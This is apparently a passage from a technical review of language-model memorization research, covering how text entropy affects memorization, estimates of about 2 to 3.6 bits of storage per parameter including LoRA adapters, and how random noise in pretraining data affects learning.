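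Other researchers have found the opposite. Yizhan Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed an *Entropy-Memorization Law*, under which models reproduce high-entropy training text less accurately. They developed this further in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (2026). Jing Huang and colleagues found shuffled text harder to memorize than the original. Catal, Rani and Gall found in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) that models were more likely to memorize code that compresses well. But these studies differ in what they count as memorization and how often the text appeared in training.

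| Study | Text | Repetition | Measure | Easier to memorize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speicher and colleagues | Random letters | Equal | Passes until all tokens are right | Higher entropy |
| Jing Huang and colleagues | Web text, original and shuffled | Equal | Longest exact continuation, in tokens | Original text |
| Yizhan Huang and colleagues | Samples of pretraining data | As it occurs | Edits needed to correct a 50-token continuation | Lower entropy |
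| Catal and colleagues | Python code | Six passes, plus natural repeats | Exact or close match over 50 tokens | More compressible code |

Jing Huang and colleagues' comparison of original and shuffled text is the cleanest of the three that disagree with Speicher and colleagues, because both kinds of text appeared equally often. They took 100 passages of 256 tokens from web pages newer than Pythia's training data, then shuffled each passage's tokens to make a version with the same vocabulary but almost no structure. They inserted each sequence into the continued pretraining of two Pythia models, 40 times for the 160-million-parameter model and 20 times for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and then prompted the models with pieces of it. In five of the six checkpoints tested, the models on average reproduced longer stretches of the originals than of the shuffled versions. Yet among memorized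 sequences, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell faster for the shuffled ones.

These two results are compatible. Shuffled text starts with a higher loss, so a model can memorize more bits of it and still make a mistake after a few tokens. With the same number of stored bits, the model can reproduce more of the original text because it can use its knowledge of English to predict the rest. Jing Huang and colleagues found direct evidence of this. Only some tokens in a memorized passage depended on the prompt that triggered it, and ordinary language modelling produced the others. *Memory Dial* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments with a training method that has an adjustable pressure to memorize. Under higher pressure, the loss fell by 7.07 on sequences of rare tokens and by 5.19 on sequences of frequent ones, but it remained higher for the rare ones.

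Yizhan Huang and colleagues gave models 100 tokens of a training text and counted the edits needed to turn each model's continuation into the true next 50 tokens. They pooled samples that needed the same number of edits and calculated the entropy of the token frequencies in each pool. For OLMo 2 7B, this entropy rose almost linearly with the number of edits, from about 4 bits for perfect continuations to about 11 bits for completely wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.945. For individual samples, the correlation was only around 0.6.

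This kind of entropy depends on how varied the vocabulary is, not on how well the preceding text predicts the next token. Ordinary text can reach 11 bits per token on this scale because it uses thousands of different words, but when context is taken into account, the estimated minimum for English is only about 2 bits. The strings used by Speicher and colleagues have between 1 and 4.7 bits per token on either scale, so on the vocabulary scale they all belong with the text that models reproduce best. In the 2025 version of their paper, Yizhan Huang and colleagues remarked that gibberish strings had unexpectedly low entropy compared with the rest of the corpus.

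There is also reason to doubt that the law mainly describes memorization. The correlation was just as high (0.965) on test questions that OLMo 2 had not seen in training, where a good continuation had to come from prediction. Entropy estimates also tend to be too low for small pools, and the pools of samples needing only a few edits were small. When Yizhan Huang and colleagues divided each pool's entropy by the maximum possible for its number of distinct tokens, the relationship reversed. The best-reproduced text used fewer distinct tokens but distributed them more evenly, which is closer to what Speicher and colleagues found.

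Catal and colleagues fine-tuned six code models on 25 Python repositories. Snippets with higher entropy, estimated by gzip compression, were less likely to be memorized, with odds ratios of 0.60 across broad types of snippet and 0.38 across types of code statement (1 would mean no effect). More frequent snippets were more likely to be memorized, and this effect was stronger, with odds ratios of 3.17 and 8.91. Software licences, which many repositories repeat almost word for word, were by far the most memorized type. Some of the apparent effect of compressibility may therefore come from repetition.

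In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models for one pass on a million 128-token sequences. For the analysis, they excluded duplicates and sequences that the original model could already complete. They then tried to predict which of the rest the fine-tuned model had memorized, and scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Pythia 1.4B, across six datasets, compressibility alone scored 0.60 to 0.78, measures based on the original model's loss scored 0.87 to nearly 1, and measures based on its gradients scored 0.82 to nearly 1. One gradient measure was how much a single training step on a sequence lowers the loss on it. Some memorized sequences had a low loss from the start, and others had a high loss that fell quickly after one step. The memorized sequences that were hardest to predict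 had a high loss that fell slowly.

### How far the results can be reconciled

Most of the disagreement about how many repetitions a model needs comes from comparing different kinds of text. To reproduce a passage exactly, a model has to store whatever it can't predict. Prose is more predictable than shuffled text, so it should need fewer repetitions. In the random strings used by Speicher and colleagues, a model can predict nothing beyond the alphabet, and their result concerns how quickly it can learn which letter goes in each position.

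Memorizing a random string may be easier with a large alphabet, partly because short prefixes are more distinctive. In a string of 1,024 letters over a two-letter alphabet, a given stretch of ten letters will probably also occur elsewhere, and half the time a different letter follows it there. The training updates from the two places then conflict. With 26 letters, a stretch of five is almost certain to be unique. Speicher and colleagues suggest this explanation, and Li and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that text is harder to memorize when similar beginnings have varied continuations.

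The gradient suggests another reason. An update that spills over from another position changes the gap between the right letter and any one rival only if it raises one of them more than the other. If all letters start with equal probability, this always happens with a two-letter alphabet but only one time in 13 with 26 letters. The larger alphabet has more rivals, but the disturbance is spread across them, so the right letter should get ahead sooner. This argument assumes an idealized network, and the experiments don't test it.

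Speicher and colleagues created strings in which each letter had a favoured successor, up to 64 times as likely as any other letter, while all letters remained equally common overall. The models learned these preferences and guessed better in the first phase, but they completed the memorization phase no sooner. This result fits neither the distinctive-prefix explanation nor the idea that strings with fewer unpredictable bits are easier to memorize. It may be partly because the measure is full accuracy, which requires the model to learn every exception to the preferences, even if it needs to store fewer bits in total. With 26 letters and a 64-fold preference, the favoured successor appears about 72% of the time, and each exception starts with a codelength of 6.5 bits, compared with 4.7 when every successor is equally likely.

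Speicher and colleagues conclude that cryptographic keys that are harder to guess are at greater risk of memorization, but their results support this only for keys of the same length that use a larger alphabet. They also found that longer random strings take more training passes to memorize, so lengthening a key from 32 to 64 hexadecimal digits would make it harder to guess and slower to memorize.

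## How many random bits a model can store

The random strings that Speicher and colleagues used took up only a tiny part of their models' capacity. To measure a model's full capacity, researchers train it on larger and larger sets of random sequences until the total amount it has memorized stops growing. Random tokens are best suited to this because their entropy is known exactly and learning one sequence doesn't help the model predict another.

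### Memorized bits and capacity

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, write the measure, which they take from Morris and colleagues, as a formula. If the sequences come from a known distribution $Q$, and $\ell(x)$ is the codelength of sequence $x$ under the trained model, the *memorized bits* of $x$ are

$$m(x) = \max\left(0,\; -\log_2 Q(x) - \ell(x)\right)$$

The term $-\log_2 Q(x)$ is the codelength of $x$ under a model that matches the distribution but was not trained on $x$. For $T$ tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of $V$, it equals $T \log_2 V$. Tan and colleagues use 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which gives 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a model encodes such a sequence in 200 bits, it has memorized 504 bits. A sequence that the model predicts worse than chance counts as zero bits memorized.

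Adding up the memorized bits of all sequences in a dataset $D$ gives $M(D)$. The *capacity* $C$ is the largest total the model reaches on datasets $D_n$ of different sizes $n$, and dividing it by the number of trained parameters $P$ gives the figure that most studies report:

$$C = \max_n M(D_n), \qquad \alpha = \frac{C}{P}$$

A model that has memorized $n$ sequences perfectly still needs $\log_2 n$ bits to encode each one, because all the sequences start from the same marker and the model has to divide its probability among $n$ possible continuations. With 800 sequences, this is 9.6 of the 704 bits per sequence, so a model can memorize at most 98.6%. In one experiment of this size by Tan and colleagues, the model reached 98%.

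A model can't memorize more bits than its parameters occupy, apart from at most one bit per sequence to mark whether the model helps compress it. This is because the trained model and the sequences compressed with its help make up a two-part code, which on average can't take fewer bits than the sequences contain. A 16-bit parameter can therefore hold at most 16 bits, and in practice it holds much less.

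### The plateau at 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters for *How much can language models memorize?*, first posted in 2025 and published at a conference in 2026. The models they trained on random tokens had at most about 20 million parameters, and each trained for a million steps on a fixed set of random sequences.

On small datasets, the models memorized nearly everything, so the total number of memorized bits grew with the size of the dataset. On larger datasets, the total levelled off at a limit proportional to the number of parameters. This limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 for models trained in 32-bit float32. Researchers usually quote the figure as 3.6. Going from 16 to 32 bits doubles the space each parameter occupies but adds only 0.32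 memorized bits per parameter, so nearly all of the extra precision goes unused for storage.

When the data exceed a model's capacity, the model memorizes about the same total number of bits, but fewer per sequence. At 3.5 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can memorize 3.5 million bits, or about 5,000 sequences of 704 bits. If it trains on 10,000 such sequences, it can memorize only half the information in the average sequence. If the memorized information is spread evenly, 5.5 bits per token remain unmemorized, so the model would give the right token a probability of about 2% and be unable to recite any of the sequences.

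With real text, by contrast, the number of memorized bits rose as the dataset grew until the model reached its capacity, then fell because the model began to generalize. Near this point, the loss on unseen text showed *double descent*, in which error falls, rises and then falls again as the size of the dataset or model changes. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left to store each passage separately can lower its loss further only by learning what the passages have in common. Random sequences have nothing in common beyond their format, so the number of memorized bits stays at the plateau.

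The 2025 version of the paper described the change as the start of *grokking*, in which a model begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. The 2026 version no longer uses the word in its summary. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, give a reason to distinguish the change from grokking. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, which follows a learnable rule. Some models had room to memorize the whole training set but generalized immediately. Memorization came first roughly when a model could memorize an equivalent set of random answers faster than it could learn the rule, so model size alone did not decide the outcome. Running out of capacity may push a model towards generalizing, but a model with plenty of room can also generalize if the pattern is quick to learn.

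### Why other measurements are lower

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender chosen at random. These details amount to 47.6 bits per person. Each name adds $\log_2(N_0/N)$ bits, where $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million) and $N$ is the number of people. With a million people, a name adds 7.3 bits, so the dataset contains about 55 million bits.

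When models saw each fact 1,000 times, the best ones stored just over 2 bits per parameter and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made little difference in models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. Compressing the trained parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce the stored knowledge, but compressing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. This agrees with Morris and colleagues' finding that most of the numerical precision is unnecessary for storage.

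The experiments with biographies and those with random tokens measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the codelength of the names and attribute values, so anything a model stores about the biographies' wording uses parameters without adding to the score. Their models also had to connect a person to the same facts across many differently worded sentences. After fine-tuning, the models could answer questions about these facts, whereas a model trained on a random sequence only has to continue it in its original order.

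Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. They trained small transformers on random subject-relation-object triples, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact, and searched for the smallest network that got every fact right. In datasets with 1,560 to 49,920 facts, these networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. The figure stayed close to 2 with up to 40 times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li used, which suggests that too little training does not explain the lower estimate. But requiring a perfect score probably lowers the figure, since a model can usually store more bits in total if it is allowed to make mistakes.

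Basareh and colleagues instead describe their main result as a capacity that grows exponentially with the network's width. That result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for every entity and relation. In the largest experiment, the network had a width of 19 and only 4,617 parameters outside the table, while the facts contained about 700,000 bits. That would be more than 150 bits for each of those parameters, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so the embedding table, which made up 99% of all parameters, must have stored most of the information. When the table is included, the bits per parameter level off as the dataset grows, in line with the linear rule.

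Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that roughly $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough to memorize $N$ facts. The same limit applies here, because $N$ random facts contain an amount of information proportional to $N$. With only about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, each one would have to hold more bits as $N$ grows. If the parameters have fixed precision, their number has to grow in proportion to $N$.

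Song and Ye measured a much lower value, 0.785 bits per parameter. Each of their examples paired four random input tokens with one random label from a vocabulary of 115, which gave the network 6.85 bits to memorize. The networks had about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Training used strong *weight decay*, which pulls parameters towards zero, and *dropout*, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step. Developers use both to discourage memorization. Training stopped after 100 passes without an improvement in the loss. An example's score could be negative, so confident wrong predictions cancelled some of the stored bits in the total.

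Song and Ye did not test how much each of these choices lowered the figure. Having only one label per example is probably not the main cause, because Basareh and colleagues also scored one token per fact and reached about 2 bits. Song and Ye describe their result as what the networks achieved, not an upper bound. They needed it only to compare networks trained in the same way.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 bits per parameter in one-layer models and 1 bit in 12-layer models. They used 100,000 random 100-bit strings and made some much more frequent than others. In training a 12-layer model, the most common string appeared about 4 million times and the rarest about 40 times, so many strings had few chances to be stored. The counting is also coarse, because a string counts as 100 memorized bits if the model predicts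 at least 90% of it correctly and as zero otherwise. A model that is 90% sure of every bit has saved only about 53 bits. Nguyen and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for each model size, and they warn that the estimate may depend on all these choices.

| Study | What the model had to store | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Sequences of random tokens | Every bit saved, including partial memories | 3.51–3.83 |
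| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | Bits saved on names and attributes | 2 (1,000 exposures) or 1 (100 exposures) |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples | All facts, if every one is right | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Bits saved, minus bits lost to wrong predictions | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 100-bit binary strings | 100 bits per string at 90% accuracy | 0.5–1 |

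All five studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, provided the count includes the embedding table. Only their estimates of bits per parameter differ, and these are compatible because each measures how much one training method stored. The estimate of 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter comes from the longest training on the easiest kind of recall, so it is the best available estimate of what such a network can hold.

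### Adapters

The small add-on matrices that LoRA trains form an *adapter*, which developers can share as a separate file. That file may carry information about private training data. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W + \frac{a}{r}BA$$

where $a$ is a fixed scale. $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, and training changes nothing else. The number $r$ is the adapter's *rank*. For a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the adapter has $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ parameters.

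Tan and colleagues trained adapters on their 704-bit sequences and, for comparison, trained all the parameters of the same small model. The table gives the memorized bits per trainable parameter after 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 steps. In a transformer, MLP layers process each position separately, while attention layers carry information between positions.

| What was trained | Trainable parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
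|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

The result for the whole model is close to the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in float32, and replicates it with a different training schedule. Adapters stored less, between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. Their total storage grew with rank as about $r^{1.13}$, faster than their parameter count.

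These figures depend heavily on training length. The values at 16,000 steps are 14–34% below those at 256,000 steps, so a short experiment would underestimate how much an adapter can leak. Growth slows, but the last doubling of training still added 2–7%. More data made little difference by comparison. After 128,000 steps, the rank-16 adapter had memorized 620,000 bits on 2,048 sequences and 653,000 bits on 8,192.

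Rank-1 adapters for the pretrained language model Qwen2.5 stored 2.2 bits per adapter parameter in the 0.5-billion-parameter version and 2.0 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version after 16,000 steps. The adapter for the smaller version reached 2.5 bits after 64,000 steps and was still improving. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 10 megabytes of random data, or 625,000 keys of 128 bits.

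### The deficit of a pretrained model

A pretrained model initially predicts random tokens worse than chance because it was trained on ordinary text. Before any adapter training, the small model that Tan and colleagues had pretrained on Wikipedia text needed 1,165 bits on average to encode a 704-bit sequence. Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 and Pythia-70M needed 1,958. Tan and colleagues call the excess over 704 bits the *deficit*. An adapter must eliminate a sequence's deficit before the formula counts any bits as memorized.

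The adapter could in principle remove most of the deficit for all sequences at once by learning only their format, in which every token is one of 2,048 equally likely ones. But training on far more sequences than an adapter could hold sometimes left every sequence above 704 bits, for a score of zero. An adapter with this score may still have learned something, because the formula ignores progress made before the codelength drops below 704 bits.

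The deficit probably explains part of the low capacity measured on the smallest Pythia models, which was 0.73 bits per parameter for Pythia-70M and 1.05 for Pythia-160M. It can't explain all of it, because Pythia-410M had a slightly smaller deficit than Qwen2.5-0.5B but still reached only 1.32 bits per parameter.

In *Memorization for Good*, Stevens and Su (2023) tried to use a language model's memorization for encryption. They trained only 1,000 numbers, which a fixed random projection turned into changes to all 124 million parameters of GPT-2 small, and the model still memorized 100-token messages of random bytes perfectly. What the model had learned to predict from ordinary text interfered with memorization, so they put a random identifier in front of each message to help overcome this. A randomly initialized copy of GPT-2 could not memorize messages efficiently with so few trained numbers,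 which suggests that pretraining helps a model store noise.

Tan and colleagues found another possible reason for such a failure. A rank-16 adapter on an untrained network stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the network pretrained on Wikipedia. But the untrained network's highest possible score for a token was about 3.8, while the other 2,047 scores stayed near zero. By the softmax formula, this limits the token's probability to

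$$\frac{e^{3.8}}{e^{3.8}+2047} \approx 0.02$$

Even a perfectly memorized token would take about 5.5 of its original 11 bits to encode. Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that multiplied all the scores. With this change, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the untrained network and 2.96 on the pretrained one. An adapter can therefore store random data without the pretrained model's knowledge of language, as long as the network can make confident predictions.

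### Where the bits are stored

After 256,000 steps, adapters in the MLP layers stored 51% more than adapters in the attention layers with nearly the same number of parameters. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, where training was shorter, the MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 0.53. Attention adapters on that model were sensitive to the learning rate, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

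Allen-Zhu and Li found that attention layers can store facts too. With 1,000 exposures, models without any MLP layers reached the usual 2 bits per parameter, but with 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Tan and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed with more training. On the small model, the MLP adapter stored 93% more than the attention adapter after 16,000 steps, 65% more after 64,000 and 51% more after 256,000. Attention layers seem to store data more slowly, and nobody has trained the adapters long enough to see whether the attention adapter would catch up.

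Nguyen and colleagues directly tested what the MLP and attention layers each learn in one-layer models. They trained a model on one set of random strings and then on a second, which made it forget the first. When they restored the old MLP weights and kept the new attention weights, the model again predicted the first set better than chance. The MLP had stored information about the particular strings. The attention heads had learned to read from fixed groups of positions and give the MLP a summary that identified the string, which worked for both sets.

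This may also explain why the models of Speicher and colleagues memorized each new random string faster than the last. When Nguyen and colleagues switched to a second set of strings, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training, an effect they call *meta-memorization*. The largest one-layer model memorized some of the new strings after seeing them once. The strings share no structure, but the task of telling them apart is the same each time, and a model can get better at it.

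### The ceiling for an 8-billion-parameter model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is a little under a quarter of the 16 gigabytes its weights occupy in a 16-bit format. If the model stored nothing else, it could hold 225 million 128-bit keys. At 2 bits per parameter, the number falls to 125 million.

The calculation assumes that the text before each key identifies it. If the same text came before all 225 million keys, choosing among them would take almost 28 bits per key, so the model could save only about 100 bits on each.

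An ordinary model must also use its parameters to store grammar, facts and skills. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' estimate of the irreducible loss is about 0.46 bits per character. At 4.5 characters per token, a training set of 10 trillion tokens would contain about 21 trillion bits that no model can predict, roughly 700 times the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model. Most random strings in such a training set appear only a few times, far fewer than the thousands of exposures in the capacity experiments, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that low-value data in the mix can further reduce how much a model stores.

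The figure of 3.6 gigabytes is also an extrapolation. An 8-billion-parameter model is about 400 times larger than the largest that Morris and colleagues trained on random tokens and 16 times larger than the largest in the biography experiments. The linear rule held across the ranges tested, but no one has filled a model of this size with random data. Many large models use a *mixture of experts*, in which only some of the parameters process each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even with 32 experts, the capacity of such models per parameter, counting all parameters, was lower than that of ordinary models by a factor of only about 1.3.

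Training on a real task may use very little of a model's storage capacity. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems and measured how much better it predicted those answers than the answers to unseen problems. They then subtracted the difference found in adapters trained on other problems, which left about 193 bits, or a tenth of a bit per problem. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could have held more than 4 million bits.

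## What noise costs the learning of everything else

An 8-billion-parameter model can store only a tiny fraction of the unpredictable bits in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, but the bits it doesn't store could still do harm. Random strings might take up storage needed for useful facts. They might also use up training steps and disturb what the model has learned from other text.

### Random labels

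Researchers first studied this with image classifiers. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave 50,000 training images random labels from ten classes, and standard networks still learned all of them. The labels contained about 166,000 random bits in total, or 3.3 bits each. On new images, the networks did no better than chance.

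Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomized some of the labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose early in training and fell later. This happened because the networks learned the patterns that many images share before they memorized the wrong labels. Images with a common pattern push the parameters in the same direction, while the network has to learn each wrong label separately.

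An image classifier trains on each mislabeled image many times, whereas a language model trains on most random strings only once or a few times.

### Junk biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect on language models by adding junk to their invented biographies. One eighth of the training tokens described useful people, and they later measured how much the models had stored about them. The rest described junk people from a separate set of 100 million. When a model saw each of 50,000 useful people 100 times, it saw the average junk person less than once, so it could store almost nothing about the junk. The table compares what the models stored about the useful people with what they stored after 100 exposures without junk.

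| Junk in the training data | Exposures per useful person | Useful facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 (baseline) |
| 100 million people | 100 | 1/20 |
| 100 million people | 300 | 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1/1.5 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1/1.3 |
| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 1/2 |
| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 300 | 1 |
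| 1,000 people | 100 | 1 |

The result for 1,000 exposures understates the harm from junk, because the baseline had only 100. Without junk, 1,000 exposures double the stored amount to about 2 bits per parameter, so at equal exposures the junk cut storage by a factor of about 2.6. Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, since Allen-Zhu and Li tried more learning rates for the runs that went badly.

Junk about only 1,000 people did no harm, even though each person appeared tens of thousands of times. Their facts amount to about 65,000 bits, which a model can easily memorize. It then gives the right tokens a probability near 1 and the gradient almost vanishes, whereas junk that never repeats keeps producing large updates throughout training.

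### Random tokens

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture on 8 billion tokens of web text plus random tokens, which were nearly uniform over the vocabulary and made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. The effect of 5% noise was slightly larger in a 774-million-parameter model, whose loss was 0.4% to 1% higher than without noise, depending on the point in training.

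To test the usefulness of what the small models had learned, Ru and colleagues froze them and trained simple classifiers on their internal activations. Average accuracy on four text classification tasks was 71.2% for the model trained without noise and 71.3% for the one trained with 20% noise. The models trained with noise had a slightly lower loss on text from arXiv and Wikipedia.

For one type of noise, Ru and colleagues drew token numbers from a narrow bell curve, which lowers the entropy from nearly 16 bits per token to about 11. When this noise made up 5% of the data, it raised the loss on clean text less than uniform noise did. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points with the simplest classifier but did not fall with a slightly larger one.

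The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured only rare facts, while Ru and colleagues measured average loss on web text and did not measure rare facts. That average depends mostly on grammar, common words and common facts, which a model can learn from almost any document, so a model could lose most of its rare facts with little effect on it.

### Less text or harmful noise?

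If noise replaces part of the text and the number of training steps stays the same, the model is also trained on less text. Ru and colleagues found that the increase in loss was even smaller when they compared models after equal amounts of clean text.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained 160-million-parameter models and replaced some of the 2,048-token training sequences with uniformly random tokens. Their results, in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, can be used to separate the two effects at higher noise levels. The table shows the loss on clean text in nats.

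| Share of noise | After 10,000 steps | After 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 |

After 20,000 steps, the model with 50% noise had seen as much real text as the clean model had after 10,000. Its loss was 3.656, compared with 3.627. So of the total gap of 0.150 nats at 20,000 steps, the missing text accounts for 0.121 and the noise itself for about 0.029, or a fifth. (The split is approximate, because the learning rate follows a different schedule in a longer run.)

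This probably also explains why the same share of noise raised the loss more in this experiment. After 10,000 steps, 10% noise had raised the loss by 0.9%, about as much as 20% noise did for Ru and colleagues. Ru and colleagues' models went over the same web text 20 times or more, so seeing a fifth less of it made little difference. Guo and colleagues' models saw only 0.66 billion tokens in 10,000 steps and were still improving quickly.

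Guo and colleagues also trained a model on only random tokens for 500 steps before starting on real text. This did no lasting damage, as the final loss was 3.621, slightly lower than the 3.627 without this stage.

Noise may harm some abilities more than the average loss suggests. In models with 1 billion parameters, 15% noise raised perplexity from 114 to 160 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word from its wider context. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 62.7% to 61.6%. The models trained for equal numbers of steps, so part of the damage again comes from the noisy models seeing less text.

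### Whether the model can recognize noise

Ru and colleagues added their noise as one long block, and Guo and colleagues replaced whole sequences with noise. In both cases, a few tokens are enough to identify the noise, and the model can then spread its probability evenly without changing how it predicts ordinary text.

Ru and colleagues' theoretical explanation depends on this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of noise. For a model trained only on clean text, let $p_c$ be $e$ to the power of minus its loss on clean text, and $p_n$ the same for noise. Suppose that giving up a small amount $\varepsilon$ of $p_c$ lets the model raise $p_n$ by $\varepsilon/k$. Its average loss on the mixed data then changes by approximately

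$$\Delta L \approx (1-\alpha)\frac{\varepsilon}{p_c} - \alpha\frac{\varepsilon}{k\,p_n}$$

The change is positive, and so not worth making, as long as

$$\alpha < \frac{k\,p_n}{p_c + k\,p_n}$$

For uniform noise, $k$ is large because a model that already spreads its probability evenly can barely improve its predictions. The argument assumes that noise and text never follow the same preceding tokens, which fails when a hash appears in the middle of a sentence or configuration file.

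Suppose instead that a share $\alpha$ of the tokens in every document is random and nothing indicates which ones. Even a perfect predictor must reserve probability for noise at every position, which adds $-\log_2(1-\alpha)$ bits to the codelength of each non-random token. This is 0.07 bits at 5% noise and 1.15 bits at 55%. The random tokens also make the preceding text harder to use. Real keys and hashes fall in between, since a prefix or an equals sign often comes just before them.

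Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, showed that noise inside documents can also make training fail. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on documents with random tokens scattered through them. In some runs, the loss rose far above its previous minimum and stayed there. This happened more often with more noise and in larger models, especially deeper ones. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs at 5% noise. Without noise, none of the 20 runs at any model size failed.

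Noise drawn from only five tokens was the most harmful, although it has far less entropy than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary. The choice of tokens hardly mattered. Zhang and colleagues used small sets because hashes also contain only a few kinds of characters. They suggest that Ru and colleagues saw no failures because they tested a narrower range of noise. Normalizing the vectors that the attention layers compare, a known remedy, prevented every failure, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had failed without it. In runs that didn't fail, more noise still meant a higher loss on the clean tokens. Filtered web text probably contains much less noise than any of these experiments used, so the failures are more a warning about raw data than an estimate of the usual harm.

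Guo and colleagues found that models trained on noisy data increasingly attended from noise tokens to earlier noise tokens. They interpret this as a wasted attempt to predict noise from noise. But this attention may also be how a model detects noise, because earlier random tokens are the best evidence that more will follow.

### When junk looks like useful text

The junk biographies used the same sentences as the useful ones and differed only in the people they described. The model can therefore identify a useful biography only by the person's name, and only after it has started to learn about that person.

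This may explain much of the damage. Suppose a half-trained model recognizes a useful person's name only roughly, and confuses it with junk names seven times for every real encounter. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the useful person's birth city in all these cases. The real encounter pushes the city's score up by $1-p$, and each of the seven others pushes it down by $p$. (This ignores the small chance that a junk person has the same birth city.) The average push is

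$$\tfrac{1}{8}(1-p) - \tfrac{7}{8}\,p = \tfrac{1}{8} - p$$

The model's probability therefore stays near 1/8 until it can tell the names apart, and training on the junk keeps moving the probability back toward 1/8 while it learns to do so. A marker at the start of every useful biography removes most of the confusion, because the model can limit its confident predictions to text that follows the marker. Allen-Zhu and Li did not tell the model what the marker meant.

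The data already contained a weaker clue, because each 512-token window held either only useful biographies or only junk. A model that recognized one name could infer that the rest of the window was useful too, but a model that recognized hardly any names yet could not use this clue. The clue seems to have made little difference, since Allen-Zhu and Li got similar results when they mixed both kinds of text in the same window.

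Random tokens don't cause this kind of confusion, since they look nothing like a biography. But an invented product serial number looks just like a real one, and training on many one-off serial numbers could slow the learning of the few that matter. The experiments suggest that noise does the most harm when it has the same format as facts the model should learn.

### Wasted updates or lost storage

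In the junk experiment, junk reduced the useful knowledge the model stored mainly by slowing learning, not by filling its parameters. At 100 exposures to each useful person, the model had seen most junk people at most a few times, far too rarely to store their facts. Longer training also recovered most of the lost capacity, which would not have happened if junk had filled the parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li had to train 80 times as long to reach 1,000 exposures per useful person with junk as to reach 100 without it.

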